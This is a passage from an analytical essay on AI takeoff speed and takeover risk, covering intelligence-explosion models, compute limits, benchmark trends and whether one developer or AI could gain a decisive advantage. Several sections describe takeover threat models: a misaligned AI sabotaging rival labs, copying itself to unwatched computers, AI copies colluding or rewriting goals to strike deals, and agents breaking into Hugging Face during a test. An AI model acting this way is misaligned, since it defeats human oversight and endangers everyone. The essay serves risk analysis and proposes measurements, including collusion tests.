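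So a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily finish in days. Even in the bottom row, where ideas never get harder to find, ten doublings take eight months, because the first alone takes four. A higher r makes the later doublings much faster but doesn't shorten the first. For all ten doublings to fit into two weeks at r = 1.5, the first would have to take about three days.

A company might get such a start if, on the day it automated the last part of the work, it had far more AI researchers than human ones and the AIs thought much faster. The gains could also be larger than the table assumes, because it counts only the number of AI researchers, and better software might also make them smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound.

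In the table, takeoff can also start slowly and end suddenly. At r = 3, the last five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, happen within one month. If the step from human level to superintelligence fell in that month, the takeoff would be fast by any definition. But nearly ten months of accelerating progress would have come first, and the company's staff would almost certainly have noticed.

### What r might be

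Whether r is above or below 1 is an empirical question, and the data are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Much of the probability lay above 1, but the uncertainty was very large, and the estimates ranged from below 1 to above it. Ho and Whitfill concluded that an explosion was hard to rule out, and noted that the measures of both research input and software output were imperfect.

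Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ran the model many times with different values of r, ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle. They also varied their guesses about how much full automation would speed up research on the first day and how far software could improve before hitting a limit. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress did.

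At ten times the recent rate, AI would make a year's progress about every five weeks. That would be extraordinary, but still slow compared with the sudden-takeover scenario. To make three years' progress in two weeks, AI would have to advance at nearly eighty times the recent rate.

The limit on software is probably the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by asking people how, and by how much, efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain. When a reader objected that their range was too narrow, one of them agreed that this was "totally fair" and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. But a more distant limit would let the loop run longer without shortening the early doublings.

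All this concerns only software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the software loop as the classic case and distinguish it from loops in which AI improves chip technology or builds more chips. The chip loops could matter enormously over several years, but they have little bearing on what might happen in a week, because a chip factory takes years to build.

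### Whether research has to wait for chips

The calculation above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI research requires experiments, which need computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

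The effect on r can be large. Suppose researchers contribute a third of research effort and chips the rest, which roughly matches an estimate that salaries made up a third of the cost of developing models. If neither can fully replace the other, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 3, near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

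This may be too pessimistic. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, and a very good researcher may need fewer. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their results were inconclusive.

There is also evidence that better algorithms pay off mainly in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a simple extreme case:

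*capability = (the smaller of algorithms and computing power) × computing power*

If the number of chips is fixed, better algorithms can raise an AI's capability only up to the limit those chips support. Further improvements to the algorithms add nothing until someone buys more chips. An AI that discovered a much better training method over a weekend might have to wait a year or two for the hardware to use it.

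Past progress may be a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve with a fixed supply of chips. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that work well without more chips. An AI that couldn't get more would have a strong incentive to look for such methods, but nobody knows how much it would find.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Eth and Davidson's model starts once AI does all the research. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. For that, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

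*(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1*

The first quantity is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to improving it. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the relation between computing power and Epoch's index. The second must therefore be at least 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

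Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself.

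They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it relies on staff self-reports. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. The calculation also ignores research inputs other than researchers' labour.

Other choices favor the opposite answer. The 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no gain. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, covering all stages of training, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate and keeping their other assumptions lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% average already exceeds. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of weak data, but I would not base a safety policy on it.

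Crossing the threshold would mean that progress speeds up without more people or chips, perhaps only for a while. It would not mean an explosion within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the work than others. If two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less, the total falls only by about half. The other process then limits further progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double in speed.

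Growth spurts could produce a real jump in measured capability, and one company might gain a useful lead from it. But they could just as easily affect only some abilities. AI improves most easily at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster or solving mathematical problems, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. An AI might therefore get much better at the research that improves these abilities while its understanding of politics or laboratory biology improved slowly. The sudden takeover scenario requires the improvement to spread to every ability needed to take over.

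### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the models so far, with r = 1.5 and a first doubling of four months, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about nineteen months. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, but he wanted to know which part of the mathematics produces it.

The models treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next one. But an AI has to design a change, test it, and often train a new system before the change is useful. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

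Capability can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit. But if each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who imagined in 1985 that AIs doing research could keep doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The speed would be infinite after four years, though no factory could build faster computers at that pace.

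Growth can thus be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite, though someone using the usual equations might conclude that an explosion was under way and calculate its date.

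A takeover doesn't require infinite intelligence, so Ord's analysis is mainly useful for considering which rounds of improvement could take only days. In his examples, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but repeatedly rewriting the scaffold around the same model soon stops helping. In the table's row for r = 3, the tenth doubling takes two days, which is possible only if the AI can by then make and use a major improvement in less than two days.

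Ord guesses that progress would accelerate as AI took over from people, then settle at a steady, much faster pace, and finally level off. He still considers this dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would go through a decade of progress every year.

Ord's argument makes a jump through hundreds of tiny improvements in a week look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a jump in one large step. A minimum generation time limits how often an AI can improve itself but not how much it gains each time, so a single training run might produce a system far better than the last one. Byrnes expects something of this kind, and results from today's language models are weak evidence about the kind of AI he has in mind. Anyone arguing for such a jump would still need to explain why the step would be so large.

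*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most of the fastest self-improvement loops tested so far level off rapidly. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without some outside check on what is correct, models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, still relies on tests and criteria that people chose.

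In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine below some critical complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI has a similar threshold ahead of it, which they propose is the ability to form and use a sufficiently complete description of one's own workings. They find no evidence that current models can do this.

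If such a threshold exists, it would give believers in a sudden takeover a mechanism they have lacked. But Zhang and colleagues argue for it by analogy, and they say their assessment of current models does not follow from the mathematics alone. An AI also probably does not need to understand itself completely to build a better AI. Human engineers build AI systems without knowing how their own brains work, and an AI could do the same by proposing changes and keeping those that pass a test.

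### Sudden progress in other technologies

The frequency of past jumps in technology is also evidence about the chance of one in AI. In *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and measured each sudden advance by the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Ten advances clearly amounted to more than a hundred years of progress at once. The first nuclear weapons, the most militarily important of the ten, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. The others include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

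Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen. The true rate is probably lower than ten in forty, because AI Impacts mostly studied cases where someone had suspected a jump. Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived, although its data on this were weak.

People often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for sudden AI progress. Explosive power did jump in July 1945, but only after more than six years of work following the discovery of fission, and the Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people. The jump surprised the Japanese government but not the people who had built the bomb. A similar AI breakthrough could shock the public even though a company's staff had expected it for years, which is not what Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe.

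However, the leap required for a sudden takeover may be modest by AI Impacts' standard. At the recent pace, a gain of 45 points on Epoch's index is about three years of progress, while AI Impacts generally counted a jump only if it was worth ten years or more. Because AI already moves so fast, a break in the trend that would be unremarkable in shipbuilding could be a very big event in AI. The index can't show whether three years' progress, or ten, would enable a human-level AI to defeat everyone.

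### What the AI record shows

Epoch's index has risen faster since 2024 but has not jumped. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to about 142 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it was about 16 points a year.

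At that pace the index rises by about 0.6 points in two weeks. A thousandfold improvement in software in that time would add about 45 points. No jump in the public data comes close to that size, even though AI systems were doing more and more of the research throughout the period.

METR's time horizon shows a similar trend. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months. The measure is now of limited use for detecting a jump, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Ord adds that the horizon could become infinite without anything dramatic having happened,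 since this would mean only that an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR uses.

Scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3, did make what looks like a leap. In this test, a system plays small, unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules itself. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. On comparable terms, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

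Percentages exaggerate how sudden this was. When a test's tasks are of similar difficulty, scores barely change while a system is well below that difficulty, then climb steeply, then level off. Treated as success rates and converted to odds, the scores rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a tripling each month in both periods. This calculation is crude because it uses only three scores, which also depend on how few moves a system needs. But it shows how steady progress on one scale can be a leap on another. Ord makes the same point about chess programs, whose progress is linear in the usual rating points and exponential in the odds of winning.

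An average can also hide a real jump. Epoch's index combines many tests, so a sudden gain on one of them barely moves it, even if that test measures the ability that matters most to a takeover. Smooth improvement can even cause such a jump. Suppose a cyberattack takes fifty steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 60%, and at 99.9% in about 95%. Someone who tracked only the success rate per step would see it rise by about five percentage points.

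For the same reasons, a large jump in a test score need not mean a large jump in power. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the same model also scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory. A score depends partly on the software around the model, and it measures performance at only one kind of task. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence of how quickly it learns, but no evidence of whether it could run a supply chain or keep a conspiracy secret.

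The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which is well placed to know but has some incentive to exaggerate. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work's findings that engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the previous year's models. The share of research that Claude leads had risen to 26% by August. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

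These figures are more consistent than they seem. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 90% to make the project go ten times as fast. Code is also only part of research, and writing eight times as much of it doesn't mean having eight times as many good ideas.

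The same arithmetic is the best reason not to be reassured by a steady rise in automation. Going from 0% to 50% automation doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. If Claude's share of the work kept rising as it did this year, most of the acceleration would come at the very end, possibly quickly. Experiments that need chips would still take time, which is why the dispute over computing power matters so much. The public record may also lag behind events, since METR's findings from inside Anthropic remain unpublished.

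### Observations that would decide it

The most informative evidence would come from a company that had fully automated its AI research, kept its number of chips fixed, and recorded how long each doubling of software efficiency took. If the doubling times got shorter, r would be above 1 in practice, even if historical estimates had put it lower. The length of those times would show whether the end of the process was likely to take weeks or years. If the doubling times got longer from the start, a runaway loop in software would look unlikely.

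No company has published such a series. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could measure and reasonably share in the meantime, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they split research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To study the chip question, they also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the results. A cheaper version would use AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

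Ord would also have companies report their generation times. If a new model still takes months to train, the company can't be making major improvements to it every few days. But he warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. For example, growth that is slow now could become much faster later.

Public monitoring would have to be much faster than it is now to catch such a jump. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant early sign of a sudden gain is how much AI speeds up AI research. Their report for the research organisation RAND, which language models largely drafted under human direction, calls for monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend instead of only extending it. One trigger it suggests for reassessment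 is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

In a real jump, an AI system would make several years of ordinary progress within a few weeks on many unrelated tests that its developers had not seen, with the same surrounding software and no matching increase in computing power. That would show that Yudkowsky was right. Evidence against a jump can only accumulate gradually. If a company fully automated its research and capability still took months to double half a year later, a leap within days would look very unlikely for that kind of AI, although a new kind would have to be measured separately.

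## Would one AI system get far ahead of all others?

A jump in capability does not by itself produce a single winner. If the method behind the jump reaches five companies within a month, there will be five very powerful systems, and each will have to take the other four into account. One developer could also pull slightly further ahead every month, without any jump, until its rivals no longer mattered. The case for a sudden takeover therefore has to explain separately why one AI system would get far ahead of the rest.

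### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

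Hanson thought the team led by Douglas Engelbart came closest to being a real UberTool. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a long head start on the most powerful invention of the century and a plan for compounding that lead, though he never claimed that he would take over the world. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

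Hanson had also worked in AI for nine years. In a remark Grace quotes, he said he never saw one reasonable choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with another, and that getting a lot of detail right mattered more. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates his view with gears leading to the steam engine and then the railway, as various people added each step over decades.

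Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he called recursivity. A computer mouse does little to improve the brain that has to invent the next tool, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking also becomes better at making further improvements. He therefore looked for precedents in the evolution of human brains rather than in farming or industry. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he predicted that such a process would either stall or become too fast for people to follow, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce a pace in between.

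He also doubted that a community has any inherent advantage over a single mind. He argued that people do research in groups to make up for their individual irrationality. If several separate brains were more efficient, he said, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. This is a poor argument, because evolution had no easy way to produce the four-headed design.

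Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the second best. The gap widens if past success brings more resources, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something. It narrows if competitors buy from each other, share standards and learn what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out any others that existed on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added two factors: recursive self-improvement, and whether one competitor's use of a resource keeps others from using it. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly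 defended computers could keep other AIs out of them.

Later events favour Hanson on the narrow question of whether a small team could get far ahead on its own. A later commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which tries to score the debate, notes that the importance of computing power is surprising on Yudkowsky's model. AI has needed so much of it that only a few rich companies can buy enough, and several of those companies have kept pace with one another. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI does the research, and that remains open. Another commenter on the same page would postpone judgment on most of the questions for this reason.

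### How long a lead has to be

Bostrom argued that how much a developer's lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A developer two months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival started, but the same lead would hardly matter in a takeoff that lasted ten years. According to Grace's summary, he put the lead in some historical technology races at a few months to a few years, which would be long enough for one project to get far ahead in a fast takeoff and possibly in a moderate one. Even a rival that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes may fall far behind, because the leader is by then improving fastest.

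Bostrom thought that rivals might fall far behind even if they monitored the leader closely, since they would still need months to change their approach. One reader in Grace's group asked why they couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another answered that they might be slow to admit that their own approach had lost, and that the code might be written for different computers. Copying the leader is harder to rule out now than in 2014, because the weights of a modern model are the finished system. A rival that stole them and had enough suitable chips could catch up in a day.

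In the same discussion, Christiano objected that leaders usually do not want to keep a technology to themselves. They sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. War gives them more reason to keep it, but then the weaker parties share what they have, until only a handful of blocs remain.

### Does a short lead grow?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if Christiano was right about gradual growth. He assumed, like Christiano, a future resembling the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast. During the Industrial Revolution, he reckoned, a lead of thirty years was often enough to make a great power unbeatable. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. On several occasions, he thought, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier.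 At ten to a hundred times the speed, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months, and leads of that length are not unusual in technology. He put the chance that some project would get a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

The comparison somewhat overstates the leader's advantage. The German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because it depended on the trade and industry of its own time. A leading AI project similarly has to buy its chips and electricity from a less advanced world.

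Kokotajlo also answered the objection that no project can out-invent everyone else combined, arguing that a project doesn't have to if it can read what the others publish. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 20 useful ideas a month, the leading project keeps 3 more to itself, and each of ten rivals keeps 2. After a year the leader can use 276 ideas and each rival 264, so the leader is ahead although it produced only a small share of the total, and its margin grows every month. Christiano replied that projects trade. If the ten rivals pooled their secrets, each could use 480 ideas. He added that a project that refused to sell anything would also struggle to pay for computing power while its competitors' incomes soared.

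A partial answer, which a reader suggested to Kokotajlo, is to sell the service but keep the method secret. Google sells access to its search results without publishing its algorithms. *Paths to singleton*, an undated essay on how a single AI might come to control everything, points out that a rival with money can still rent the leader's AI and use it to build its own.

Kokotajlo later added a note to his argument saying it contained a big mistake. The argument is weakest where it converts thirty years into a few months. If everything speeds up a hundredfold, spying, hiring and copying speed up too, and a one-year lead becomes as hard to win as a hundred-year lead is today. No country won such a lead during the Industrial Revolution, although Britain tried to stop its machines and their designs from going abroad. But if research speeds up and the spread of ideas does not, a lead of ordinary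 length becomes much more valuable.

How much more capable the leading AI system is depends on both the developer's lead time and the pace of AI progress. Suppose the best developer is seven weeks ahead of the runner-up, and the amount of work an AI can do on a given set of chips doubles every four months. The leader's AI then does about 1.3 times as much work as the runner-up's on the same chips. If automation cuts the doubling time to two weeks and the lead stays at seven weeks, the leader's AI does about 11 times as much.

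| Doubling time | Speed at which ideas spread | Leader's head start | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | As today | 7 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Two weeks | As today | 7 weeks | 11 times |
| Two weeks | Three times as fast | 16 days | 2.2 times |
| Two weeks | Nearly nine times as fast, like research | Under 6 days | 1.3 times |

In the second row, the leader is now far ahead of its rival but has done nothing cleverer, since the rival is following the same path seven weeks later. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. In the last row, only the date has changed.

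Kokotajlo expected something like the second row, because people would still work in companies and governments and would leak secrets at roughly the usual rate. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its own bomb. Part of that delay came from having to get uranium and build factories, though, and much of AI is easier to copy. AI systems might also be very good at copying, since they could study a rival's product, guess how it works and test the guesses, or break into the rival's computers. Something between the second and third rows seems most plausible at first, and the gap might narrow later as copying became automated too.

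Even an elevenfold advantage in efficiency would amount to only about 16 points on Epoch's index, based on the relation between the two in Cunningham and colleagues' work. That is slightly less than the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which appeared thirteen months apart. For a seven-week lead to be worth a factor of a thousand, the doubling time would have to fall to about five days.

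### The gaps in 2026

The seven weeks in the example are close to the present situation. By one count, the top place on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly four months behind the best closed ones. At the index's recent pace, seven weeks correspond to about two points and four months to about five.

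Several companies were competing closely, and the lead kept moving between them, even though AI did much more of the research at the end of this period than at the beginning. This is mild evidence against the idea that being ahead already helps a company get further ahead, since in that case the same company should have stayed in front for longer and longer.

However, the count records when companies released their models, and a company that loses first place may have had a better model in testing for months. The count also doesn't measure the size of the lead, which may be a fraction of a point. And because the index is an average, it could hide a developer's long lead in a single skill such as hacking.

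### What could make them wider

The leader could widen the gap most simply by no longer releasing its best models. Competitors can currently use the leader's latest system to write code and plan experiments, so each release helps them catch up. If the leader kept its best models internal, only the leader would benefit from them. Outsiders would see only the older, released models, so the race would look close to them even as the gap grew.

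*Paths to singleton* describes when a developer might stop selling its AI's time and devote all of it to self-improvement. As long as extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, stragglers profit from catching up, but the leader does not profit from going much further. Hiring an expert to save half a cent per sale is worthwhile for a restaurant chain with thousands of branches, but not for a single restaurant. Similarly, the next improvement to an AI may not be worth its cost until the market has grown. But if investment in intelligence came to earn more than any other investment, the leader could make the switch, and with increasing returns, nobody would catch it. It would have to survive without customers for a while, so the strategy works best for a company with very patient investors, or for a government that can fund the project by taxing everyone else's growth.

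Computing power can turn a modest lead in software into a large one. Suppose every other developer is as good as the runner-up, and total AI work is the number of chips multiplied by how much each chip can do. A leader with the 1.3-fold advantage in the table would need 43% of the world's AI chips to match all the others combined. With the elevenfold advantage, it would need 8%, which a very large company might control but a small laboratory would not. This calculation leaves out experiments, factories and armies, and assumes that all the chips are in use. Still, it suggests that the dangerous case is a big developer with a fairly short lead rather than a tiny one with a brilliant idea. Byrnes would disagree, because he expects a new idea to give even a tiny developer a large enough advantage.

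Rivals can also try to close the gap by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that sabotage is relatively easy and that the AI superpowers are already in a state of MAIM. To keep it stable, the paper recommends clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for each side to see what the other is building.

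In a race this close, sabotage that sets the leading project back seven weeks cancels a seven-week lead. That is true however fast the technology is moving, provided the attack comes in time. But a state must first notice the project, be convinced that it is close to a decisive lead and accept the risk of war, and if the takeoff lasts only days, the state will probably not decide in time. Nuclear history also suggests that states hesitate, since two preventive attacks were discussed but never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

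Sabotage can also help the stronger side, because a successful attack on the runner-up widens the leader's lead. An AI could carry out such attacks by itself, as Sable does to the companies competing with Galvanic. MAIM is meant to restrain governments, which have cities and voters to lose. A system that had already copied itself to computers nobody was watching would have much less to lose from a missile strike on its original data centre.

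### When many copies count as one system

All this assumes it is clear what "one AI system" is. A popular model runs as many thousands of copies at once, for different customers with opposing interests. If the copies act together, the model's share of the world's computing matters more than how capable each copy is. Otherwise, even the most capable model on Earth may not be a contender for power. Grace made this point in 2014 in response to Bostrom's argument. She wrote that all the copies of an AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts, and there would still be no takeover if different parties controlled them. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies.

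*Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as a single agent. This is reasonable if the goal is a state of the world, such as the largest possible number of paperclips, because the copies don't care which of them makes the paperclips. The assumption fails if each copy wants something for itself, such as a high score on its own task, because copies with identical weights then have competing interests. Training by reward could produce either kind of goal, or a mixture.

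To work together, copies also need a way to find each other and reasons to trust each other's messages, especially if their owners have given them different instructions and memories. OpenAI's agents worked together when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they were all running inside one company's test. Copies at rival banks or in opposing armies would find it harder to coordinate, and a developer could add to the difficulty by training some copies to report the others.

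Ord notes that AI research by AI could let a single misaligned system corrupt every later one. A series of apparently different models would then in effect be one contender. AIs from different companies might also unite. *Paths to singleton* suggests that a weaker AI with 30% of a pair's combined resources might surrender if the winner promised to spend up to 30% of the total on the loser's goals. The winner could guarantee this by rewriting its own goals. The treaty between the American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* is a bargain of this type. If such deals are possible, a race that looks close on every benchmark could still end with one system in charge. But the two AIs would have to be able to check each other's goals, and nobody can yet reliably check the goals of even one AI.

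### How much advantage is decisive

No one knows how much military power an elevenfold advantage in AI work would give. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise the missiles, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any that were fired. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition, which requires control of the world against all opposition.

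*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay by an independent writer, gives a definition that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. This requires less than total control. One of Grace's readers had objected that a dominant AI would need to hunt down every small, hidden AI. Another replied that it would only have to keep them weak, as the essay's definition also implies.

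The condition about willingness is more questionable, and Bostrom deliberately left it out. The essay includes it because a weapon gives no real power to an actor that would never use it. In the late 1940s only the United States had atomic bombs, and some senior officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The condition is sensible for governments, but it is easier for a misaligned AI to meet because the AI could use methods that no democracy would consider. The essay's example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of people and spares a chosen few, which would be useless to an elected government but might suit a terrorist group.

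The essay then lists three conditions for nuclear deterrence: the victim must be willing to strike back, must still be able to, and must be able to hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. An advantage is not decisive if all three still hold. The third can hold even for an AI with no population to protect, because a nuclear war would wreck many of its power stations, chip factories and data centres. Until the AI can rebuild these without people, it is easier to deter than a fanatic who does not mind dying.

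The essay is a framework for a planned series rather than a set of findings, and it gives no estimate of how large a lead would meet its test. It concludes that decisive advantages are less likely in a slow takeoff, where several projects advance at the same time, and it expects takeoff from today's language models to take months to years at best. It also suggests that an actor confident of winning would use the first adequate weapon it had, because waiting would let competitors catch up. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's account, in which the AI waits until it is nearly certain to win, though an AI only seven weeks ahead could not wait very long before competitors caught up.

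### Measuring the lead

The most useful number would be the leader's head start divided by the doubling time, which is about 0.4 with the figures above. If it stays there while research accelerates, ideas are also spreading faster and no one is pulling far ahead. If it rises to 3 or 4, a head start of ordinary length has become a large gap in productivity. At 10, the leader's AI would be a thousand times as productive as the next best.

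Public data can show the gap between leading developers only roughly, because they leave out unreleased models. For a better measure, outside evaluators would have to run the same tests on each major developer's best internal system, on the same dates, and report at least the size of the gap. They could also record how long a new method takes to appear at a second company, and use past discoveries as a baseline to check whether that time has been falling as quickly as the doubling time.

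Researchers can already test whether copies of one model would collude. They could assign the copies to work for opposing parties, give them a chance to collude against both, and measure how often they do, then repeat the test with models from different developers. If copies of the same model colluded often but models from different developers did not, it would be as important to track a model's market share as its test scores. If models from different developers colluded just as readily, having many developers would offer much less protection than the number of close competitors suggests.

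## Could an AI quickly build the means to kill everyone?

Even an AI far ahead of every rival would be a program running on other people's computers, so it would need some physical means to kill everyone. In the strict version of the scenario, it designs and builds that means within days or weeks. Yudkowsky has used molecular nanotechnology as his example since 2008, and the Sable story adds an engineered disease. Whether either could be built that fast depends partly on chemistry and biology, and partly on how much a very capable AI could work out without experiments.

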